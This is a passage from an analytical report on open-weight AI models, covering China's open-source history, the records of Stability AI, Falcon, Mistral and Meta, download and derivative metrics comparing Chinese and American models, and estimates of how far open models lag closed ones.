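Neither study tested whether a country's software got closer to the best in the world. The French rule also increased the state's demand for open software, whoever had written it, which is closer to encouraging the use of open models than to publishing them. Advocates often cite the total value of open-source software instead. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, quotes Nagle's estimate that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion. Even if that estimate is right, it gives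 no reason to think that the value goes to the country that publishes the software.

### China before language models

Chinese companies used open software long before they were known for publishing it. Xu, who used to work at GitHub and at PingCAP, one of the companies in his history, dates the arrival of Linux in China to 1994, when a Chinese researcher brought it home from Helsinki. The turning point came in 2008, when Alibaba, then Asia's largest database customer, began replacing its IBM servers, Oracle databases and EMC storage, which were expensive and could not keep up with its growth. It set aside a billion yuan a year to move to ordinary servers and its own version of MySQL, an open-source database, and switched off its last IBM minicomputer in May 2013. Xu credits the project with lower costs, better engineers and the beginnings of Alibaba's cloud business.

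Alibaba's experience supports the weaker claim from the previous section. Open software let a company that was behind learn quickly and cheaply, without a foreign supplier's permission. Alibaba learned from Western software, though, so its experience shows the benefits of other people's openness.

By the mid-2010s Chinese programmers were producing major open projects. PingCAP began one of them, the database TiDB, in 2015, taking inspiration from a Google paper. Alibaba had developed another database, OceanBase, to replace Oracle. In 2019, while still closed, OceanBase reached the frontier by breaking the world record on TPC-C, a standard test of database speed. But it had few users outside Alibaba's group of companies, while TiDB was spreading, so OceanBase's owners published its code in 2021 to compete for users.

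An executive at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which looks after many of the programs that run data centres, told *Computer Weekly* that most Chinese-led open-source projects came from companies that wanted to build trust and expand globally. By 2025 China ranked second in the world in open-source contributions, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Trends and Insights of China Open Source Ecosystem in AI Era*.

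Writers disagree about the government's role in this. Xu says it did very little until 2021, when the industry ministry included open source in its five-year planning, and that officials followed the programmers' lead. The Open Source Observatory's *Open Source Software Country Intelligence Report*, a European Union publication, stresses substantial state support for the industry. OSW (2025), a research centre in Warsaw, describes open source as Beijing's chosen way to narrow the gap with the United States, because it spreads the cost and risk of new technology. If OSW is right, the effects of openness and public money in China are hard to separate.

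Xu thinks this history led directly to DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Volunteer groups such as Kaiyuanshe, founded in 2014, taught Chinese programmers how to license code, review it and run a community, and the AI labs now do all of this well. His evidence for the link is weak. He asks whether DeepSeek's founder ever attended one of the programmers' annual celebrations, but doesn't answer. He shows more convincingly that China had a large pool of engineers who had learned from open code, and many of them would have been available to closed labs too.

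### Merging code and modifying weights

Linux improves because its users' changes are merged into one shared version. A programmer who fixes a fault sends the change to the people who maintain the program. They review and merge it, everyone receives it in the next version, and the next programmer builds on that version. Anyone may legally fork Linux, meaning start a separate version, but DeVault argues in *AI in Linux* that in practice nobody can, because the project is too big to maintain alone.

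With models, almost every modification is a fork. Suppose a law firm trains Qwen further on contracts. Even if it sends the new weights to Alibaba, no separate piece of them contains the improvement, because training slightly changed a great many numbers, most of which also affect how the model writes code or answers questions about history. Researchers can average the weights of several derivatives of the same model, and the result sometimes keeps the skills of each. But when Alibaba trains its next model from scratch, the old adjustments don't fit that model's weights. So Qwen's many derivatives are not comparable to the same number of improvements to Linux.

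Frontier AI also costs far more to develop than Linux did. Torvalds could start Linux as a student with a personal computer, whereas training a frontier model takes far more money than volunteers can raise. The nineteenth-century cases show that high costs need not prevent collective progress, since furnaces, mine engines and steel mills were expensive too, but costs do affect who benefits. In Cornwall, engineers could not easily add most improvements to old engines, so a mine had to pay for a new engine to get the full advantage. A published training method likewise improves no model until somebody pays for a training run that uses it, and a lab with ten times as many chips as another can try more of these methods.

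Advocates of open models have a good reply to the point about merging, which is that methods accumulate even if weights do not. Cornish steam engines developed this way. Engineers published what they had built and how well it worked, and each new engine drew on all the earlier ones. DeepSeek's latent attention spread to Moonshot and Z.ai in much the same way. Technical reports on open models are a fair equivalent of the *Engine Reporter*, and they support the ecosystem view better than any comparison with Linux does.

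But the groups that got ahead by sharing had some protection from outsiders. Cornwall's engineers, foundries and mines were close together and often had the same investors. Cornish inventions could take years to spread elsewhere. For example, a useful boiler gauge invented in 1833 was still "almost unknown out of the county" in 1844. The American steel mills shared technology under licence, and a tariff protected them from imports. DeepSeek, by contrast, publishes its papers for anyone in the world to read.

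Some protection may remain, because reading about a method may not be enough to use it. Gilmour could not get his own loom to work until a weaver with experience of English looms showed him how. Similarly, labs whose engineers know one another and have built similar models may learn more from a technical report than other labs do. That would give Chinese labs an advantage over countries with few experienced AI engineers, but a much smaller one over the United States, which has plenty.

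## Did earlier leaders in open models reach the frontier?

Four developers outside China led in open models before Chinese companies took over around the end of 2024: Stability AI in Britain, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, Mistral in France and Meta in the United States. None turned that lead into a lasting place at the frontier, though Stability kept up with closed image generators for about a year and Meta almost matched the best closed language models in July 2024.

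### Stability AI

Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022, turns a written description into a picture. Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 already did this, but only as online services, whereas Stable Diffusion ran on a good gaming PC. Outside programmers quickly improved it. For example, ControlNet, an add-on from Stanford researchers, let users specify the pose of a figure or the outlines of a room. Stable Diffusion only made images, so it is a narrower test of the ecosystem view than a general language model would be.

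Britain's part in the model was also fairly small. Researchers at a Munich university and the New York company Runway designed it, a German nonprofit called LAION compiled the training data, and Stability, a London startup, mainly supplied computing power rented from Amazon.

In Stability's own test in mid-2023, people slightly preferred pictures from its newer SDXL model to those from Midjourney 5.1. But the add-ons earned Stability very little, and it spent far more on computing and staff than it took in. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive in March 2024, and the main researchers behind Stable Diffusion left around the same time. Several of them founded Black Forest Labs in Germany, whose FLUX models became the leading open image models that August. Stability found new investors, and by late 2025 it was mostly making production tools for music, games and advertising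 companies.

### Falcon

The Technology Innovation Institute, a government-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi, published Falcon-40B in May 2023 and Falcon-180B in September. Each topped Hugging Face's ranking of open language models. In *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023) called Falcon-180B the best open model and one of the three best language models, along with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 Large.

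Falcon-180B was in third place but still far behind GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. It scored 70.6%, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.5% for GPT-4. It came closer to GPT-4 on tests of common sense, and nearly matched it on one. Almazrouei and colleagues thought training compute probably explained most of the gap with GPT-4, which had reportedly used four to five times as much. The Emirates took the lead in open models using American hardware. Training Falcon-180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud.

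Some of the expertise soon left. Three of the paper's authors founded a startup, Adaptive ML, in 2023. Another, Guilherme Penedo, joined Hugging Face and worked on FineWeb, a public collection of web text that any lab can train on. The institute turned to much smaller models. The largest in its Falcon-H1 family of May 2025 had 34 billion parameters, and a reasoning model it published in January 2026 had 7 billion. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), presented to a Harvard class in October, includes a timeline of key open-weight models that lists no Falcon model, even for 2023.

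The Emirates have since invested heavily in data centres. In May 2025 they agreed with the United States to build a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI among its first users.

### Mistral

Two of Mistral's three founders had worked on Meta's first Llama model before they started the company in Paris in 2023. Mistral released a small model that September and a larger one, Mixtral 8x7B, in December. In Mistral's own tests, Mixtral matched or beat both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks, so it was probably the best open model. But GPT-3.5 was a year old by then, and GPT-4 had been on sale for nine months.

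In February 2024 Mistral released its next flagship, Mistral Large, as a closed model, and has mixed open and closed releases since. It came closest to the frontier with Mistral Large 2, whose weights it published in July 2024 for non-commercial use. The November version of that model scores 128.5 on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, slightly more than any Llama model of the time, but OpenAI's o1-preview, which was already out by then, scores 134.6.

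Mistral did not reach the frontier with closed models either. Mistral Medium 3, a closed model from May 2025, scored 134.2, while OpenAI's o3 had reached 144.2 a month earlier.

Mistral returned to open weights for its flagship with Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. When it announced Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, it published the scores before the weights, and Meta released a stronger open model in the meantime. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than any Western one available before that week. Mistral is still one of Europe's leading AI companies, but it is well behind the leaders in both rankings.

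### Meta

Meta released the first Llama to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights within about a week. In July it released Llama 2 for both research and commercial use. According to Fortune (2024), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended this by writing that "it would unlock more progress if the ecosystem were more open".

Zuckerberg also had business reasons. In an open letter of July 2024, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", he complained that Apple's rules limited what Meta could build on phones, and he did not want to depend on a competitor again for AI. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it lost few sales by giving models away. He predicted that future Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025. This prediction was very close to the strong form of the ecosystem view, applied to one company.

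The early Llama models were far from the frontier. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the period on four benchmarks that were popular then, set the best result at 100 and averaged the scores. Llama 2 scored 39.9, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an older OpenAI model, scored 75.7.

Meta came closest to the frontier with Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on nine of 16 tests and lost on seven. Epoch AI's index gives it 128.1 points, compared with 128.4 for GPT-4o and 130.0 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cloutier and colleagues found a wider gap, with 86 for the Llama model and 95.5 for GPT-4o, perhaps because they used fewer and older tests.

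Part of the explanation is that Meta used as much compute as its closed rivals. It used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 50 times as much as for the largest Llama 2. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 2.7 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since the companies don't publish the figures.

Progress at the frontier had also slowed, which gave Meta time to catch up. Cloutier and colleagues write that OpenAI made GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, rather than smarter. TIME reported Epoch AI's estimate that Llama 3.1 405B matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release.

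*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes the improvement mainly to better and more varied data and to larger scale, but it also credits some outside work. Meta trained the model on human preferences with a method that Stanford researchers had published in 2023, and selected web pages about mathematics and code in a similar way to DeepSeek. Published research therefore helped Meta, as the weaker claim would predict, but that research had not grown out of Llama.

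On 12 September 2024, seven weeks after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI launched o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering. It scored more than six points above Llama 3.1 405B on Epoch's index. In October, Air Street Press (2024) still wrote in a summary of its annual *State of AI Report* that the gap between open and proprietary models "appears to be no more", though it partly acknowledged in the same summary that this was already out of date.

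Llama 4 followed in April 2025. Maverick, the larger of the two versions Meta released, scored 133.5. Twelve days earlier, DeepSeek had released an updated V3 that scored 136.2, so Meta no longer led even among open models. Maverick trailed OpenAI's o1 by seven points and trailed o3, which came out eleven days after Llama 4, by more than ten. Meta also damaged its credibility. According to Fortune (2026), it later admitted to boosting some benchmark scores with special, unreleased versions of the model.

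Meta planned a much larger Llama 4 model, called Behemoth, but delayed it after disappointing tests and then dropped it, according to a New York Times report that Product Hunt's *Meta abandons AI?* summarises. Meta's chips and its lead in open models were not enough to reach the frontier, which is hard to explain on the compute view. Zuckerberg had said that Meta would own about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, more than almost any other company, yet DeepSeek overtook it with far fewer.

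#### Closing, and opening again

Zuckerberg then rebuilt the company's AI group. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, largely to hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. For comparison, Mistral's record funding round in September 2025 raised about $2 billion. That summer, EMARKETER's *Meta splits AI division, cancels frontier model, and braces for departures* noted that Meta's managers were also arguing about whether to give up open models.

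Muse Spark, the new group's first model, came out in April 2026 with closed weights. *Life After Llama* described it as leading on some health and image tests but weak at coding. R&D World (2026) reported that one independent ranking placed it behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It also scored below two Chinese open models from around the same time, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most of the benchmarks Kan and colleagues looked at. In July, Meta charged for a model for the first time with Muse Spark 1.1 (TheSequence, *Spark, Compute, and the Two Metas*, 2026).

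A month later Zuckerberg changed course again. Meta published Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop, and a 6,500-word essay in which he argued that American open models should be the best in the world. Meta had trained Glimmer by distillation from the closed model Muse Spark, according to Nolan (2026) in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*.

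Two releases in October illustrate the new policy. On 12 October Meta launched the closed Muse Wonder, which *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) describes as built to run personal and professional agents. Lambert wrote that on traditional benchmarks it was behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and about level with the leading OpenAI and Google models. Three days later Meta announced an open model with 816 billion parameters in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Lambert thinks the open model was most likely an older closed model, Muse Spark 1.2, with extra safety training.

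Muse Spark Open was the strongest American open model by a wide margin, but it was weaker than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which had been out for two or three months. Its lead among American open models lasted only a few weeks, since Amazon's Ergo was ahead by the start of December. Its licence has more conditions than those of many open models. For instance, companies with more than $20 million a month in revenue need a separate agreement to use it in their products.

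Meta got back near the frontier with a closed model, and its open models are now based on its closed ones, the reverse of what you'd expect under the ecosystem view. It is too soon to know whether outside work on the new Muse Spark Open will help Meta's next closed model.

### How much four cases can settle

For most of 2023 and 2024, the United States led both in open models and at the frontier. Meta accounted for most of the American lead in open models, while OpenAI, and later Anthropic, led at the frontier. OpenAI had released ChatGPT before the first Llama and GPT-4 before Llama 2, so its lead can't have come from Meta's openness. The fact that one country held both leads therefore doesn't by itself support the ecosystem view. When the open lead passed to China, American companies stayed at the frontier.

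The four cases are good evidence that leading in open models is not enough to reach the frontier, but much weaker evidence about whether it helps. Britain, France and the Emirates had far less computing power and private capital than the United States, so their developers would probably have missed the frontier with closed models too. Hardly any challengers reached the frontier in these years, whether or not they published their weights. Aleph Alpha, a German company that sold access to its closed Luminous models, had stopped competing to build the largest models by September 2024. The American startup Inflection also kept its models closed, and most of its staff left for Microsoft in March 2024.

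Some developers may also have led too briefly to use outside research in their next model. Falcon and Mixtral each led for a few months. Even Meta, which led for most of two years, published only three generations of Llama in that time. Cornwall's engineers, by comparison, shared their designs for decades.

Meta is the most informative case because it had the money and chips that the others lacked. It came closest to the frontier in 2024, when it released its models openly and matched its rivals' compute, and again in 2026, when it kept its best model closed. Between those dates it also changed its leadership, staff, training data and data centres. Kan and colleagues expected it to have more AI computing power than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026, though part of that runs recommendations and advertising. Meta had also assigned about 3,000 engineers to write training tasks. With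 so many changes at once, nobody can say how much closing its models contributed to the recovery.

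## Who leads in open models now, the United States or China?

China leads in open models on almost every available measure. Its developers publish the most capable open models, and people download, modify and run Chinese models more than American ones. The size of the lead is much less certain. In one study of downloads, China was 1.3 percentage points ahead of the United States, while in another, Chinese models had 59% more downloads than American ones. American companies have published several large open models since the summer of 2025, most recently Amazon's Ergo on 1 December 2026.

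### The Chinese developers

Alibaba publishes its Qwen models in many sizes. According to Lambert and Brand, the Qwen3 generation alone had 66 models, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters. Qwen3.5 followed in February 2026, with versions of up to 397 billion parameters. The small Qwen models run on a laptop or a cheap chip, so they suit students, hobbyists and companies with simple tasks.

The other leading Chinese developers are better known for large models. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in the spring of 2026, and MiniMax released M3 the same year. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.3 on 4 September, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, is the strongest open model. Some of these companies now attach conditions to their licences. For example, companies that sell access to Kimi K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot once their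 revenue passes $20 million.

From January to July 2026, China's largest new open model each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's summer survey. In five of those seven months, the largest original American model had fewer than 130 billion.

### The American response

OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. A timeline of key open-weight models that Lambert showed a Harvard audience in October 2026 has four entries after gpt-oss, all Chinese (three GLM models and Kimi K3).

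Nvidia's largest open model is Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion parameters. Nvidia also publishes much of its training data, which makes Nemotron more useful for research than most open-weight models. But Nemotron 3 Ultra is much weaker at difficult tasks. When Amazon (2026) launched Ergo, it compared eight open models on 12 tests, and Nemotron came last on every one.

Thinking Machines, a startup founded by former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati, released the 952-billion-parameter Inkling in 2026 and Inkling 2 Small that autumn. In mid-November, *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) called Inkling 2 Small the best Western open-weight model in a while, but still far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

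Ergo became the best American open model two weeks later. It has 1.1 trillion parameters and is the first open-weight model that Amazon developed itself. Amazon reported that Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three of its private tests, which use tasks from Amazon's own businesses. Kimi won eight of the nine public tests. Amazon considers the private tests the fairest because it kept their data out of training, but a model built by Amazon's engineers may still suit Amazon's kind of work better. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), Amazon optimised the model for its own chips. Like Nvidia, Amazon can therefore gain from an open model by selling the computing power to run it.

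#### Nvidia's change of chief executive

On 12 November 2026, Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive after 33 years and left the board. Cameron reported in *Who could replace Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO?* (2026) that the finance chief, Colette Kress, would run the company while the board considered internal and external candidates.

Lambert called the resignation a major setback for American open models and thought they had lost a powerful defender in Washington. Nvidia still has a financial reason to support them. If a few closed labs buy most of its chips, they can afford to design their own and push Nvidia's profits down, whereas open models create many smaller customers. But Lambert saw the generous funding as Huang's personal bet. He expected the new management to concentrate on delivering chips over the next two years and thought the funding would very likely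 end. He made this forecast two days after the resignation, when the search for a successor had just begun.

Losing Nvidia's money would probably affect researchers more than the quality of the best American open model. Nvidia publishes more of its data than most large companies do, but Ergo, Inkling 2 Small and Meta's Muse Spark Open are all stronger than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

### When China took the lead

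Interconnects runs the *Open Models Dashboard*, which updates download and derivative counts for American, Chinese and European models daily. But in *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all existing measures of adoption "incredibly imprecise". The most detailed published figures come from the ATOM Report and from Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), who had access to Hugging Face's internal download records for *Economies of Open Intelligence*.

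| Measure | When China overtook the United States | Figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' blind ratings of each country's best open model | December 2024 | China still ahead in January 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
| New derivatives | Between late 2024 and May 2025 | 70% Chinese in February 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
| Open-model tokens on OpenRouter | By June 2025 | 72.7% Chinese in January 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
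| All downloads of about 1,500 language models since November 2023 | Late July 2025 | 1.15 billion Chinese and 723 million American by March 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
| Downloads of new models of every kind, after filtering | Year to August 2025 | 17.1% Chinese, 15.8% American | Longpre and colleagues |

Total downloads were the last measure on which Chinese models overtook American ones, partly because the total includes years of earlier Llama downloads. In March 2025 Chinese models had 97 million downloads and American ones had 177 million. Chinese models were ahead by the end of July, so they must have gained downloads faster than American ones for much of the spring and summer.

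DeepSeek-V3 made China's best open model better than America's in December 2024, and most of the growth in use of Chinese models came afterwards. This matters for the ecosystem view because China's popularity can't be what first made its models better than American open ones. Lambert and Brand explain that people usually choose the best open model available, so a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in use. Popularity could still have helped Chinese developers improve later models, but the adoption figures alone aren't enough to tell whether it did.

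### Downloads

Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files on Hugging Face as a download, whether it comes from a person or a program. Qwen accounts for about four-fifths of the downloads of Chinese models, or 942 million of 1.15 billion. Llama, the most popular American family, has 476 million.

Small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, account for about three-quarters of downloads. In February 2026 six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

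Hugging Face's download count can greatly overstate or understate how much a model is used. Software developers run automatic tests many times a day, and each test may download a small model again. For example, Longpre and colleagues found that tests of vLLM, a popular program for running models, automatically download OPT-125M, an old Meta model that people barely use. But a company might download Kimi K3 once, copy it to its own servers and use it to serve a million customers, and Hugging Face would record a single download. The count also leaves out downloads from other websites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, so it probably understates use within China.

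Longpre and colleagues tried to remove automatic downloads. They counted each user at most once a day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. They also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, since those are mostly automatic. Their data run from June 2020 to August 2025 and cover 851,000 models, including ones for images, speech and search.

China had 17.1% of downloads and the United States had 15.8%. Both shares are small because individuals with no listed affiliation had 33.8% and international or online groups had 23.8%. Many of these people and groups repackage company models. The largest single account belonged to the community around LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer. The account had 16.4% of downloads, more than DeepSeek and Qwen together. When someone downloads the community's compressed copy of a Qwen model, it counts towards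 an online group and not towards China.

Other ways of counting give China a much larger lead. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* used data from the same project and reported 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States. Its count of 2.7 billion Chinese downloads exceeds the paper's total of 2.2 billion for all countries, so it must include many downloads that the paper filtered out. Hugging Face's own spring report gave China 41% and the United States 36.5% for the year to February 2026, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. China leads in all three comparisons, by margins ranging from about one percentage point to 16.

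The filters also change the ranking of the Chinese companies. DeepSeek had about twice Qwen's share in the filtered data, but Qwen had several times as many downloads as DeepSeek in the ATOM Report. Automatic downloads and repackaged copies of small Qwen models probably explain much of the difference.

#### Comparing models of the same size

Lambert and Brand use a score called the Relative Adoption Metric to compare a model with others of similar size and age:

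RAM = D / C₁₀

D is a model's total downloads a given number of days after its release. C₁₀ is the total for the tenth most downloaded model in the same size class at the same age. For example, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had 166,000 downloads after a week. The tenth-ranked model in its size class had about 24,000 at that age, so Qwen's score was about 7.

Some American models score very high on this measure. The larger gpt-oss model scored 20.3 after 180 days, and Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, scored 11.0 after 60. China's DeepSeek V3.2 never reached 1, but another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5, scored 20.2 after 30 days in the largest size class. And gpt-oss had few strong rivals of its size. The next most downloaded model in its class was one that Mistral had released in April 2024.

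These scores suggest that developers will readily use a good American open model when one exists. China's lead in downloads is due in large part to how many models its developers publish, particularly small ones, and does not necessarily mean that users are tied to those developers.

### Derivatives

Making a derivative takes at least some work, so it usually indicates more interest than a download does. Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by a tag in which the uploader names the original model. They count only derivatives with more than five downloads and leave out copies that have only been converted to run on personal computers.

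The lead in new derivatives of open models has changed twice. European models, almost all from Mistral, accounted for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 4% by February 2026. Meta had the largest share of any company in the second half of 2024, and Qwen then overtook it. By February 2026, Qwen accounted for 69% of new derivatives, and Chinese models as a whole accounted for 70%.

Uploading a model is free, so people can also inflate the count of uploads. Lambert and Brand say that spam that got through their filter caused most of the spike that appeared to put Qwen in first place as early as June 2024. Most uploads also get little use. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reports that 85.6% of all models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads.

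According to the same article, most of the American open models with more than 100 billion parameters published between January and July 2026 were derivatives of Chinese ones. Many of these derivatives are compressed copies, or versions that Nvidia and AMD adapted to their own chips. Making these is often closer to packaging than to research, so the figure does not by itself show that American labs now do their main research on Chinese models.

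### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes for its customers. This measures actual use, which download counts do not. The ATOM Report uses these figures to compare the ten most-used open models each month. Meta's share of the tokens processed by those ten fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. DeepSeek's share reached 75.6% in June 2025, when China's lead was already clear.

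Chinese models have since done well against closed models too. 龙 reported in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that the six most popular models on the site in July 2026 were all Chinese, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 seventh. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

But OpenRouter's customers are not typical. Developers who use only Claude or ChatGPT can buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI and have little need for a service that switches between models. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter's figures because they cover a limited set of users and models and favour models that are hard to get elsewhere. The rankings can also change quickly. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it had 27.2% of open-model tokens. Token counts also rise when a model writes longer answers or a provider offers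 it for free.

Much of the use of open models happens outside OpenRouter. According to Lambert, Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for businesses, told its customers this autumn that it processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models they have customised. OpenRouter's rankings don't show whether those models were built from Qwen, Kimi or gpt-oss.

### Research papers and surveys

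Counting the papers that use each model would be the most direct test of whether researchers are working on a country's models. Lambert's Harvard lecture lists the main open-weight models used for research. Every model on the list up to July 2024 came from Meta, and every one since September 2024 is a Qwen model. The lecture's list of fully open models includes OLMo and Tülu from Ai2 and Pythia from EleutherAI, another American nonprofit, but no Chinese models. American developers therefore still lead in the models researchers need to study training data.

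Simply counting mentions in papers would also be an imperfect way to measure which models researchers use. A paper may mention Qwen only to compare it with another model, and papers often appear months after the experiments. Closed labs publish little of their research, so the count would mostly miss the models they use.

Company surveys can cover private use that no website records. In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach finished products. But these figures compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, so they cannot show whether or when the lead changed between the countries. Someone who tries an open model once a month also counts the same as someone who runs a business on it.

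### Popularity and capability

Downloads are a poor guide to capability, even among Chinese companies. Moonshot makes the strongest open model but has a small share of downloads. Most Qwen downloads are of models small enough to run on a laptop, and a lead in downloads of such small models is very weak evidence of who could train the best model in the world.

Downloads of very large models are more informative about quality, because few people would go to the trouble of running one if a smaller model worked as well. The ATOM Report found that DeepSeek had 47% of downloads of models with more than 250 billion parameters. By May 2026, eight of the ten most downloaded models of that size were Chinese, and the other two were versions of Llama 3.1 405B. Token use on OpenRouter also partly reflects quality, since customers can switch models at any time, but many choose a weaker model because it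 is cheaper.

Derivatives and research papers measure the outside work that, according to the ecosystem view, helps a country reach the frontier. They don't measure how close the country already is. If that view is right, China's lead on these two measures should later lead to better Chinese models.

The United States could regain the lead in capability among open models well before it regains the lead in use. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* suggested that America might have the smartest open models again in 2026, even if far fewer people used them. Ergo came close to taking the capability lead in December, but by 5 December it had been out for only four days, too short a time to tell whether many developers would choose it over Qwen or Kimi.

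## How far behind the best closed models are the best open ones?

At the start of December 2026, the best open model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model on the index Raschka used. Other estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from about three months to ten, mostly because they use different tests and different rules for deciding when an open model has caught up. Closed labs also leave some finished models unreleased, so the true lag is probably longer than the lag behind publicly available models.

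### How to calculate a lag

An open model's lag is the number of days between its release and that of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model on 3 December, scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. No better open model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

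The 64 days measure how quickly Moonshot caught up with Fable 5.1, and the 93 days measure how out of date the best open model was on 3 December. A lag grows by one day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so an average over all days is higher than an average over release days. For example, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out in July. If no better open model had come out after it, it would have been more than 190 days behind when K3.1 Pro's weights appeared.

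The open model's start date can also be unclear. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that Moonshot's customers could use the new model from 24 October, 11 days before anyone could download it. That date is the better one for comparing Moonshot with Anthropic, and it gives a lag of 53 days, but a comparison of open models with closed ones should use the date the weights were published.

Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323. Claude Fable 5 reached that level on 9 June, so Ergo was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December and 177 days behind two days later. That puts it 84 days behind Kimi.

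Equal lags in time can correspond to very different gaps in score. Kimi was about as far behind Claude Fable 5.2 in time as Ergo was behind Kimi, but more than twice as far in points. Closed models took from 9 June to 1 September to gain the 14 points between Ergo's level and Kimi's. In the next three months they gained another 31 points, reaching Fable 5.2's score of 368.

Researchers also disagree about which date to measure the lag from. Suppose a closed model comes out in January, the first better closed model comes out in April, and an open model matches the January model in June. Raschka's method gives a lag of five months, because closed models reached that level in January. Epoch AI measures from the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than the open one, which gives a lag of two months, because closed models surpassed that level in April.

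#### Looking backward and forward

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched it on several benchmarks 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. A backward-looking measure counts those 130 days as the lag in January 2025, because it shows how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open model. A forward-looking measure counts them as the lag in September 2024, because it shows how long open models took to match the best closed model of that time.

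People usually want to know the forward-looking lag for today's best closed model, but nobody can calculate it until an open model catches up. As of 3 December, no open model had caught up with Fable 5.2. An average that left out such cases would be too low, because the models that take longest to match are the most likely to be left out. Most published estimates are therefore backward-looking.

### The main estimates

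Epoch AI estimated the average lag on its capabilities index in October 2025 and again in May 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the US government's evaluator, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used outside data for the general estimate in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A comparison of 17 benchmarks from 2026, nine public and eight private, gives a separate figure for each kind.

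| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models since January 2023 | 3.5 months on average |
| AISI | Open and closed models, outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open model on each day from January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
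| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months |
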